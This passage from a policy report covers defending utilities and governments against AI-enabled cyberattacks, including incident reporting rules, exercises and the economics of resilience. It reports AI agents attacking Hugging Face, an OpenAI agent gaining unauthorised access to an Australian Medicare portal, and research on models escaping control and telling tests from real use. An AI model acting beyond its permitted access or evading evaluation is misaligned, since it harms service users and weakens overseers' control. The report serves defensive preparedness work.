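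Ten runs are too few to show that the newer version is better at this task, because a gap at least this large in its favour would appear by chance about 18% of the time if the two were equally good. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence. It focuses on operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck among Cooling Tower's ordinary office computers, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial ones. The newer version completed the whole simulation in 3 of 10 runs. Both versions have the same name, so a utility can't judge the danger just by watching for new products.

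AISI gave the models initial access to networks that nobody was defending. It concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside, but it can't say whether the model would defeat well-defended ones. The results may also understate what a patient attacker could do, because the models got further with more computing and AISI stopped them at a fixed computing budget.

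Defenders matter most when an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds in 30% of runs has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent tries (1 − 0.7⁵). Halving its success rate per try lowers that chance only to 56%. If staff instead notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out, the chance stays at 30%. Noticing intruders quickly may therefore protect a small utility more than making each attempt somewhat harder.

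Operators have been getting slower at detecting cyber incidents. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed 696 people who work on industrial systems. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that 34% had an incident in the past year. They detected 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in 2024 and 2025.

### Why industrial equipment is hard to protect

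Industrial controllers are often old, and operators can't simply take a water system offline to patch them, Yiyi Miao of the security company OPSWAT says in *Iran's cyber attack strategy is 'perfect weapon' against US* (Combs, 2026). John Strand, who owns a security company, says in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) that some old systems can't even be isolated without disrupting the plant.

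Equipment makers and contractors often maintain these systems remotely. If a utility cuts off their remote access, they have to send a technician to each site, and a small town may wait days for one. The United States has 152,000 public water systems, which often lack defences, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Many are too small to employ a security specialist.

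In July 2026 attackers exploited these weaknesses on a large scale. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* says officials suspect hackers backed by Iran, though investigators have not confirmed it. Estimates of the number of water systems involved range from more than 100 to several hundred. McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that the attackers targeted over 30 in Minnesota alone. Blaze Media's *Now that everything is computer, it only takes one disgruntled employee* (2026) reports that some of the state's operators were locked out of their own control devices, and that there was flooding and loss of pressure. At least one facility went completely offline. The attacks did not cause widespread shortages or contaminate the water.

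The attackers did not need an advanced AI model. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that many of the devices should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with other systems. AI makes such devices easier to find. In another SANS survey, covered in Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), 44% of respondents named devices reachable from the internet as a way in for attackers, up from 33% in 2025. Small utilities used to rely on going unnoticed, but automated scanning has made that much less safe.

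### Listing equipment and disconnecting it

Hardening starts with a list of every device that runs the service, what it connects to and what it depends on, including phone lines, fuel deliveries and outside companies. Without this list, a utility may protect its main plant and forget a remote pumping station. Such lists are often incomplete. Greig reports that only 7 of 22 US civilian agencies had fully met a requirement to list their networked operational technology, two years after the deadline. An operator can test its list by sending someone to a few randomly chosen sites to look for unlisted devices. If any turn up, there are probably more elsewhere.

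Dependencies between systems are easier to miss than the devices themselves. In late 2026 US officials stopped flights across the country, and MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* reports that the transportation secretary blamed one badly configured router. The Hindustan Times opinion article *How AI Can Prevent More System Outages* suggests using AI to find and rank other such weak points. That could help, but a model can only analyse connections that somebody has recorded or that it can scan.

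The next job is to disconnect from the internet everything that does not need it. This is the quickest step and would probably have stopped many of the July attacks. It fails when connections come back, for example when a contractor fits a mobile modem so that he can adjust a pump from home. Newsbomb's *Ιρανικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις κατά κρίσιμων υποδομών των ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of NBC's reporting, says that the attackers mostly got in through equipment connected directly to mobile modems. A scan of the utility's own internet addresses may miss these modems, because their addresses belong to a phone company. If the utility pays for the lines, they will appear on its monthly phone bills, which someone can compare with the list of devices.

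### Separating networks and checking identities

Operators separate the office network from the one that runs the pumps. This separation tends to weaken as staff add exceptions for convenience and carry files across it. In the SANS survey on AI threats, 24% of respondents named USB sticks, laptops and other portable media as a way in, up from 15% a year earlier. An operator can test the separation by disconnecting the office network for an hour at a quiet time. If pumps stop or screens go blank, the plant depended on an unlisted connection.

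Operators also need to be confident that the separation between their office and control networks has held during an attack. In May 2021 ransomware reached the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company had no sign that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls, but it shut the pipeline down for five days as a precaution. An operator that can quickly prove its control network is clean has less reason to shut down.

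Controlling identities means that every person and supplier has their own account, a second proof of identity for remote logins, and only the access they need. It usually fails through exceptions, such as a password shared by a whole shift or an account a contractor kept after the job ended. A manager can find these by comparing the list of accounts with the payroll and current contracts. Plants also often approve urgent requests by phone or radio because someone recognises the caller's voice, which AI can now fake. One in five people in the same survey had encountered faked audio or video aimed at site staff. Calling back on a known number prevents most of these deceptions. To check that staff do this, a tester can phone the control room at night, claim to be the supplier and ask for access.

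### Backups, manual operation and restart

If an intruder gets through anyway, the operator needs copies of its systems that the intruder can't reach. A plant's backups have to include the programs and settings on its controllers as well as its office files. The plant also needs a laptop that can load those programs, which for a 20-year-old controller may mean keeping a 20-year-old laptop. Backups usually fail because they were on the same network as the systems they copied or because nobody had tried to restore from them. An operator can test its backups by restoring one controller onto spare hardware every few months and timing how long it takes.

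Staff may have to run the plant by hand while technicians restore the computers. Only 15% of the 696 practitioners said their critical processes could run safely that way for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know. In a separate, much smaller SANS survey, all the security chiefs expected their plants to keep running. Only 58% of the chiefs' exercises required plant managers and frontline operators to take part, though they would have to run the plant by hand.

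Staffing limits manual operation as much as skill does. Concord, New Hampshire, runs its water treatment plant with less than half the staff it would need to operate offline, according to *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH's water suppliers* (New Hampshire Bulletin, 2026). If ten operators normally cover such a plant on 40-hour weeks, running it by hand would take each of them more than 80 hours a week, which they might manage for a few days. A utility can borrow staff from its neighbours, but an attack on 30 systems in one state could leave the neighbours short too. A one-afternoon exercise won't reveal this problem, so utilities should run at least one exercise long enough to need a second and third shift.

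The last step is to rehearse the restart. Equipment often has to come back in a particular order, and the only person who remembers that order may have retired. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk. Among organisations that test their plans every year and include them in their wider disaster planning, 46% thought they could bring their most critical facility back within a day, compared with 27% overall. These are respondents' own estimates, and organisations that test may also have more money and staff. A rehearsal has failed if it needs someone who wasn't on shift or a password stored on a computer that the exercise assumes is down.

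### What three outages showed

On 23 December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three regional power companies in Ukraine, and about 225,000 customers lost electricity. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The attackers had also damaged the equipment that let control rooms operate the substations remotely, so the companies ran parts of the grid by hand for more than two months. Ukraine recovered quickly because its substations still had manual switches and its staff knew how to use them. A utility that modernises its equipment may become harder to break into but lose this way of recovering, unless it keeps manual switches.

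The damage from the attack on Change Healthcare took much longer to repair. This American company, part of UnitedHealth, handles about 15 billion health care transactions a year, including insurance claims and prescriptions. Criminals entered through a remote-access portal that did not require multi-factor authentication, and nine days later, on 21 February 2024, they locked the company's systems. Pharmacies could not check customers' insurance and hospitals could not get paid. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 74% of hospitals reported a direct effect on patient care.

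UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, but restoring its main services still took weeks, and some others took months. Its chief executive told senators that the attack had also locked the backups, and the company rebuilt much of the system from scratch. Clients could move to a competitor, but only after setting up new connections. UnitedHealth lent more than $9 billion to doctors, hospitals and other providers, which kept many of them open. A hospital that already had a second claims processor could have kept most of its income without a loan.

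The third outage was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not download the correction. Staff had to repair most of them one at a time, often after entering a long recovery key, and some companies had stored the keys on servers that had also crashed. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while most of its competitors recovered sooner.

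A company can estimate this kind of delay in advance. If 10,000 computers each need 15 minutes of work, the repair takes 2,500 hours, or five days for 50 technicians working ten hours a day. The company could recover faster by training other staff to do the repair, or by first repairing the 500 computers its service depends on most, which would take the same technicians two and a half hours.

Hurried security work could cause more outages like the one caused by the CrowdStrike update. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a group of large companies, warns in Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs* that changes meant to improve a system can interrupt service. It recommends careful testing and staged rollouts, in which a few machines get each update first. Staging the CrowdStrike update would probably have limited the crash to a small share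 of the computers it affected. Staging also leaves the remaining machines unprotected for longer, so an operator should shorten the stages when attackers are already using the flaw that an update fixes.

### When both supplies fail together

Operators often buy a second supply of something essential, such as power for a pumping station. If each supply is down 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01), or about 53 minutes a year.

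Now suppose that the supplies also share a weakness, such as a control program that runs both. If a fault in that program stops them both 0.5% of the time, the station has no power for:

**0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0051, or 0.51% of the time**

That is about 45 hours a year, some 50 times as long as the independent calculation suggested.

| Arrangement | Time with no power | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
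| Two supplies, nothing shared | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| Two supplies, shared fault 0.5% of the time | 0.51% | 45 |
| Three supplies, same shared fault | 0.50% | 44 |
| Two supplies, shared fault halved | 0.26% | 23 |

Adding a third supply saves less than an hour of downtime a year, because the shared fault stops it too, while halving the downtime from the shared fault saves about 22 hours. So a planner should find out what the two existing supplies have in common before paying for another. They may use the same fuel depot, the same login system or cables in the same trench.

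Shared faults are rare, so their probability is hard to estimate, and a planner can learn little from years without one. Attacks make the estimates even less reliable. The 0.5% might be a fair figure for accidents, but an attacker who learns about the shared program will target it at the worst moment. The operator can remove some shared weaknesses cheaply, for example by updating one control system a week after the other or keeping a hand-operated switch that works without software.

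### Relying on AI itself

Utilities are starting to connect AI to their equipment. In the SANS survey on AI threats, 37% of organisations were using or piloting it for industrial automation or control. Of the systems already operating, 26% could send data or commands back to the control systems, mostly through a cloud service. Another 26% of operators were unsure whether theirs could do so. The cloud company, the AI supplier and the equipment maker each know only their own part, and none of them documents whether the combined system can operate physical equipment, such as a valve.

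An operator can keep AI outside the plant's control system. Guidance from the US National Security Agency and other governments' cyber agencies recommends sending plant data to a separate AI system where appropriate, keeping a person involved in critical decisions, and building in fail-safes. If the AI has to send commands, Michael Hoffman's SANS report recommends placing checks between it and the controller that reject values the equipment can't handle, limit how fast a value can change, and require a person's approval for changes that affect safety.

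Human approval works only if the person can tell when the AI is wrong. CyberScoop, describing the same guidance, notes that many power and water utilities are losing skilled workers to retirement. It says the agencies advise training staff to check the AI's readings against other sensors and measurements on the plant floor. These checks take time in every shift, and operators may stop doing them once the AI has been right for a year.

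AI may also fail when operators need it most. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems struggle with cascading failures, in which one breakdown causes the next, because crises go beyond what the systems were trained for. They would limit what AI can do alone based on the complexity of the task and the harm a mistake could cause. On this view, a grid operator could let AI schedule maintenance but would keep people in charge of restoring power after a blackout.

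Another danger is that many services depend on the same few suppliers. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky had earlier warned about relying on a handful of giant cloud companies, and in *Load-Bearing*, a December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, they say they think several large outages have since proved them right. They point out that AI helps run the power grid and communications networks, while AI itself needs power, water and communications. A data centre can use its own generators during a blackout, but only while the fuel lasts. If a grid company needs AI to restart the grid and the AI needs the grid, a long blackout could leave the company with neither.

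Buying from two AI suppliers may not help if both run on the same cloud. A government order can also disable both at once. The US restriction in June shut off Anthropic's newest models worldwide, and an order covering every advanced American model would have disabled a second American supplier too. A hospital could keep an open-weight model on its own computers as a fallback, though it might be less capable and staff would have to maintain it. *The Invisible Backbone*, by the American advocacy group ARI, notes that the United States does not formally recognise AI as critical infrastructure, so the sector lacks shared planning and a map of its important assets. Operators would therefore have trouble finding out which other services rely on their supplier.

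Pendleton and colleagues mainly recommend building in resilience now by applying existing standards and practices for other risky technologies. They compare the present to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting to the internet, which has exposed them to attacks ever since. They expect changes to become far more expensive once AI is part of daily operations, and think current investment in AI can cover the extra cost. That is plausible for companies building data centres, but a town's water department has no such investment to draw on.

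The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, focuses more on such operators. The coalition is an American industry group that includes companies selling security products for industrial systems. It held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, covering basic security, AI tools for defenders and keeping services running during disruption. The IT Nerd reports that the recommendations include stronger rules for secure design, protection for old systems that can't be patched, and funding for operators who can't afford the work. In October the coalition had also asked for binding rules for federal agencies, starting with a named official responsible for the equipment.

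Some of these measures would bring the coalition's members new customers, so a government should check which ones a small utility could do without buying anything. Several of the most useful are nearly free, such as changing default passwords, disconnecting idle modems and naming someone responsible. Strand told The IT Nerd that everything in the report was good advice but that operators had needed it 15 or 20 years ago. Strand also said that such reports rarely explain how to apply the advice where shutting a system down would cut off power or water.

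Operators adopting AI today can avoid becoming dependent on it by keeping their old methods until they have shown that they can do without the AI. A water utility could switch its AI off for a full day every three months, without choosing the easiest day, and list the tasks staff could not do. If the list gets longer each time, the utility is becoming dependent on its AI supplier. It can then retrain staff or restore manual controls while the people who remember how to use them still work there.

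## Preparing governments for an AI emergency

A water company can run its pumps by hand, but governments have to do what it can't, such as finding out whether the same intruder has broken into a hospital's systems in another city, ordering a cloud company to close an account, and paying pensions when the benefits system is down. In an AI emergency, they may have to act before they know what is happening.

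*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government, defines preparedness as the ability to detect and prepare for "time-sensitive national security threats relating to AI". An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system causes or helps cause serious harm that grows too fast for agencies to handle through their normal routines. Scam emails written by AI are usually a matter for the police, but they become part of an emergency if criminals use them to shut down hospitals in several cities on the same day.

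An AI emergency may be harder for a government to diagnose than a flood or an ordinary cyberattack. In a flood, officials can see the cause, map the affected area and read their own river gauges. A cyberattack is harder to see, but it often has one main victim, whose computers hold much of the evidence. An AI emergency could come from criminals, a foreign state or a company's test that went wrong, and it could hit many sectors and countries at once. The records of what someone asked the model to do, and what it did, may be on a developer's servers abroad. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer has no such records.

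Two incidents in 2026 took much longer to explain than most emergency plans allow for. AI agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

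### Detection and the duty to report

Britain set up a National Situation Centre in 2021 to keep ministers informed as a crisis develops, a minister told MPs in the *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The United States and EU countries also have agencies that watch for cyberattacks. These bodies can see that services are failing, but usually not what a company's AI model is doing. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detecting a model that escapes control relies on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with little outside checking. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so tests may miss dangerous abilities.

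Governments therefore need companies to report. The rules differ in who has to report and how quickly:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | Applies from January 2027 |
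| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days, or 2 for serious disruption of infrastructure | Applies from August 2026, but the EU has postponed most high-risk rules |
| EU NIS2 directive | Operators of essential services | 24 hours for a first warning | In force through national laws |
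| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres, IT providers | 24 hours | Not yet law |

In the United States, the main duties on AI developers to report incidents come from states. California's law mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in that hurts nobody may fall outside it. Reports go to California's emergency office, so they are of little help to foreign governments such as Australia's. The British bill covers the victims of attacks, not AI developers.

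New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts when a developer concludes that an incident has happened. A similar rule in the Medicare case could have removed most of the 10 to 40 days between OpenAI learning of the access and the Australian government hearing about it. It would not have shortened the 44 to 74 days before that, when OpenAI did not know about the access. A useful law would also require developers to search the records of agents that can reach the internet for incidents, perhaps every week.

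Someone also has to be able to act on the report. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) points out that reporting laws assume a government can trace a harm, contain it and repair the damage, but don't specify who in government should do this.

### Who takes charge

The UK government assigns each known risk to a lead department, a system it updated in 2023, but AI fits this system badly. Mengesha and colleagues note that the national risk register treats AI as a slow-moving, chronic risk rather than a possible sudden one, and that no body has the job of working out what departments would need in an AI crisis. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he will chair. The committee could decide who should have that job, but a group of ministers is too slow to run the response to an incident.

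In the United States, a 2016 presidential directive divides the response to major cyber incidents between the FBI, which investigates, and the Department of Homeland Security, which helps victims, with intelligence agencies in support. The directive was not written for attacks by an American company's own AI model. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the most powerful models, but member states run the police and emergency services. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This at least makes AI part of routine emergency planning, but it does not show that the government could carry out the plan.

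Mengesha and colleagues suggest testing legal powers against a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers tonight. Who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and what law would let it switch the computers off? The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but that power suits products on the market better than an attack in progress. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations, including when an event disrupts supplies of money, water or power. The US government showed in June that it could almost immediately stop foreigners from using two models. In all three places, it is still unclear how fast an official could lawfully cut off an AI system running on somebody else's servers.

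### Experts, phones and money

Britain's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the EU's AI Office employ people who can examine a model. The EU has also created a reserve of private security companies that can help after large cyberattacks. These arrangements do not guarantee that the right specialist can be reached at any hour. Keeping one specialist on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes about five people, allowing for leave, so covering four specialties would take about 20. Most governments will find it cheaper to keep a few people on duty and contract with companies for the rest, but the people who know a model best may work for the company that caused the emergency. A government needs at least two outside sources of expertise, and a model on its own machines that does not refuse to read attack logs.

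Britain and the United States can send emergency alerts to mobile phones, and EU law requires member states to have a similar system. The alerts need working phone masts. Officials also need a way to reach one another without the network under attack, such as radios or satellite phones, along with a printed list of numbers. A government can easily test this by telling its crisis team that email and mobile phones are down and timing how long it takes to gather everyone.

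Aid is the least prepared part of governments' emergency response. In the US, declaring a "major disaster" makes the most federal help available, but the term covers only natural catastrophes and fires, floods or explosions of any cause. A cyberattack that stops wage payments without physical damage would fit better under a more limited kind of declaration, or under a small federal fund for cyber incidents. The EU's Solidarity Fund pays for natural disasters and health emergencies. Britain improvises, as it did in 2025 when it guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to Jaguar Land Rover after a cyberattack halted the carmaker's factories. The guarantee worked for a large company with a bank, but helping a few thousand small suppliers or benefit claimants requires rules that officials can apply the same day.

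### The attack on Britain's benefits system

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays British pensions and benefits, announced disruption to its online services on 27 November 2026 and later confirmed a cyberattack. Officials had taken the pension, Universal Credit and disability benefit portals offline as a precaution. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools and that the department had followed "a well-rehearsed plan", according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. He based the AI claim on the speed and nature of the attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions that the claim is not a finished forensic finding and that the government has not named the tools.

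The department could respond without settling that. Regular payments continued, and 600 extra staff went to the phone lines. New claimants could backdate their claims, and nobody would lose money for missing an appointment because of the attack. Digi24's *Atacul cibernetic de la Departamentul Muncă și Pensii din Marea Britanie*, a Romanian report relaying The Guardian's coverage, adds that the department warned claimants about fraudsters and told them it never asks for personal or financial details by text or email. These messages were specific and useful, but the portals were still down on the fourth day, and claimants reported anxiety and lost sleep.

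The incident also exposed a gap in the coming law, whose 24-hour reporting rule does not yet cover government services. Ministers plan only to amend the law to require a review of whether the rule should cover them.

### Three days of water

A month earlier, on 22 October, the UK government had launched "Be Ready", a campaign asking households to prepare for three days without essential services. IBTimes UK's *UK Government Emergency Preparedness Guidance Urges Supplies for Disruptions Including Cyberattacks* (2026) lists nine litres of drinking water per person, food that needs no cooking, medicines, cash, a torch and a battery or wind-up radio. People who would need extra help in a power or water cut can join a free register that alerts their suppliers.

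Advising households to store three days of supplies mainly gives emergency services more time. A town of 100,000 people needs 300,000 litres of drinking water a day, or 15 tankers carrying 20,000 litres each. If 60% of residents have stored their own, six tankers are enough, and they can go first to care homes and people who could not afford to stock up. After three days the town needs all 15, so household supplies cannot replace the tankers. Stockpiling also helps little in a long failure of payments or benefits, since few households can set aside a month's income.

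### What officials lacked in exercises

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, ran the same exercise four times with current and former officials and analysts playing the president's security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the players learn that AI agents under nobody's control carried it out.

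Before that, they had to guess who was responsible. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan, but if it was a runaway AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks, and they could not do both. They looked for "no-regret" steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening defences around critical systems and isolating suspect data centres. They also wanted a list of what to unplug first and a plan for doing it, but concluded that the United States had neither the plan nor the means to carry it out.

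*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting an AI model that the players' own government had funded, so acting against its developer meant admitting a failure. Later, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, and pressuring the developer no longer helped. Players relied on what the developer chose to tell them, and international talks moved too slowly to help. They also lost time debating whether they were in a crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand.

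If the threshold for activating an emergency plan is too low, it will cause frequent false alarms. Suppose a country's essential services report an average of one serious incident a day, all unrelated. Three or more reports will arrive by chance on about 29 days a year, and five or more on about one. A government could activate its plan at five reports in a day, or at two if they come from different sectors and involve the same attack tool. The second trigger is faster, but it needs analysts who can compare evidence from, for example, a hospital and a water company within hours.

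Other exercises have tested narrower problems. In one, reported by Breaking Defense, the US Army and 14 technology companies played through a 2027 war in which AI attacks adapted faster than human defenders arguably could. In such cases commanders have to decide in advance what automated defences may do. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that AI companies share their own worst-case scenarios with governments for exercises, which would be more realistic than those officials invent.

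Mengesha and colleagues took a more systematic approach, rating 13 of 65 possible government capabilities against a range of scenarios. Coordination, such as mobilizing institutions and acting with other countries, ranked near the top under most methods. All but one of the 13 would need preparation before a crisis. The ratings came from the research team, with at most two raters each, so they are more useful for deciding which capabilities to investigate than which to fund. The team's cheapest recommendation, that governments name a lead institution now for each type of AI crisis, does not depend much on the scores.

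### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The White House announced a US-China communication channel for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. China confirmed it the next day. By 17 November, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

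Experts disagree about what should trigger a call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, consultant Paul Triolo suggests an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If an intrusion like the Medicare one happened in a Chinese portal, it would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. Triolo also says both countries would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, because a government can't warn the other about an incident it doesn't know about.

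A hotline only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. Technical staff who speak every month about minor incidents are more likely to answer during a major one. For other countries, Chatham House suggests using arrangements that need no new treaty, such as the crisis procedures of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies.

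### The first 72 hours

In a hypothetical emergency, two water companies, a hospital group and the benefits ministry lose control of some of their systems at 6 a.m. on a Monday. All four find the same unfamiliar attack tool, running from rented servers in three countries. Nobody knows whether the attacker is a criminal group, a state or an AI agent that has escaped from a test.

| Deadline | Trigger | Decision | Owner |
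|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Same tool in two sectors, or five serious reports in a day | Start the plan and open the backup phone line | Duty officer, national cyber agency |
| Hour 3 | Signs of an intruder near control systems | Cut outside connections and run by hand | Plant manager, without asking a minister |
| Hour 6 | Plan started | Ask AI developers and cloud companies to preserve records and search for the tool | Head of the AI testing institute |
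| Hour 8 | The public has noticed an outage | Say what is down, what to do and when the next update will come | Lead agency's spokesperson |
| Hour 12 | Evidence links particular accounts to the attack | Order the accounts suspended for 72 hours | Minister, with written reasons |
| Hour 24 | People lack water, care or income | Send tankers, staff phone lines, make emergency payments | Local authorities and benefits ministry |
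| Hour 24 | Servers or victims abroad | Warn the countries involved, with technical details | Cyber agency and foreign ministry |
| Hour 48 | Two independent sources agree on the cause | Choose between arrests, diplomacy and making a developer stop its model | Head of government |
| Hour 72 | Operators have removed the intruder and tested their systems | Reconnect in stages, or ask parliament for more time | Lead agency |

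The first four decisions don't require knowing who is responsible. The cause will quite likely still be unknown at hour 48, since tracing the Hugging Face attack took nine days. In that case, the head of government makes no accusation and the earlier measures continue. A second team should take over at hour 12, because the people who started the plan will be making poor decisions by the second night.

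Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that lifting containment before removing the threat brings back the original danger, and that shutting systems down can itself cause great harm. The plant managers therefore need to know in advance which connections they can cut without stopping the town's water supply. For accidents, he favours circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that pause trading when share prices collapse.

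The agency in charge would depend on the threat. The health agency would lead the response to an engineered disease, and disease surveillance would matter more than suspending accounts. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players in a RAND exercise on such a scenario wanted better biological surveillance and early warning.

### Abuse, panic and plans that nobody practises

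Emergency powers tend to last. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents kept renewing it for more than four decades. A power to switch off AI systems could also help a government silence a critic whose website runs on the same servers. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does. But ministers used other laws during the COVID-19 pandemic, so limits on one law are not enough. In the plan above, the order covers named accounts, comes with written reasons and expires after 72 hours. A judge should be able to review it within days, and the government should publish it afterwards. An attacker might wait for the order to expire, but that risk is acceptable if officials can renew it by showing evidence.

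Worry about alarming people has already delayed preparation. The National's *UK government advises stockpiling water and food* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Burnham postponed Be Ready because it might look like a pessimistic start to his time in office. The launch was low-key, and memories of empty supermarket shelves were still fairly fresh. Disaster researchers have long found that mass panic is rare, but shops can still run out when many households sensibly rush to buy water. Advising people to add a few items to their weekly shopping, months before a crisis, avoids most of that rush. Eastern Eye's *UK households urged to stock up on food and water* reports that Defence Secretary Wes Streeting wanted people to be "alert but not alarmed".

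False alarms damage trust. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency warned residents by phone of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to send a correction. A government should write the correction before it sends the first alert.

The last objection, that plans go unrehearsed, is the best supported. Britain ranked pandemic influenza as its top risk for years, yet its plans did not fit COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Britain has since improved. The government says independent experts now check its plans for the most serious risks (Parallel Parliament, *UK Resilience Academy*, 2026). In 2027 it will run a national home defence exercise with hundreds of civil servants (IBTimes UK, *UK Households Told to Stockpile Food, Water and Medicines*), though neither this nor the expert review is specific to AI.

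*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses states partly by whether they have held an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024. A country could pass with an easy exercise. A harder one would start without notice, with deputies standing in for their bosses, and the AI developer would refuse to share its records until someone found the legal power to demand them. Organisers should repeat the exercise six months later with the same problems to see which ones the government has fixed.

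## Why too little is spent on resilience, and who funds it

Fixing the problems an exercise reveals costs money, and the organisation that pays often gets only part of the benefit. When a water company keeps intruders out, the hospital it supplies and the other firms on its network are safer too, but they don't pay for its security staff. Economists call this benefit to others an externality. A company that counts only its own savings will spend too little, even if its managers are competent and well informed.

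Suppose a protective measure costs an operator 3 million, saves it 2 million in expected losses and saves others 5 million. The operator would lose 1 million by buying the measure, so it doesn't, although society would gain 4 million (2 + 5 − 3). If AI doubled the number of attacks, the measure would save the operator 4 million, so the operator would buy it. But an operator that waits for the extra attacks before ordering will be unprotected when they start.

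### Free riders and weak links

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, imagined a round island divided like a pie, where each citizen builds a sea wall along his own stretch of coast. A storm floods the whole island through the lowest wall, so nobody gains by building higher than that, but anyone who leaves a gap is flooded along with his neighbours. Hirshleifer contrasted this with a ring of anti-missile batteries around a city, where one accurate shot saves everyone. Each battery owner can free ride, hoping that someone else will pay for an accurate battery, and the city ends up much further below the protection it needs than the island does.

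Some resilience work can be done once for everyone. One good patch for a shared encryption library can protect every company that installs it, so companies are tempted to leave the work to volunteers. Hospitals on a shared records network, however, all need good security, because an intruder needs only one way in. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) models participants whose benefits and costs differ. Where security depends on the weakest link, the participant with the least to gain relative to its costs, often the smallest and poorest, sets the level for everyone.

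A funder may protect a shared network better by spending on its weakest members. Suppose 50 hospitals share a network. In a given year, 45 of them each have a 99% chance of keeping intruders out, and five poor ones each have an 80% chance. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 50 keep intruders out is only 21%. Raising the 45 strong hospitals to 99.9% lifts that to 31%, while raising the five weak ones to 95% lifts it to 49%.

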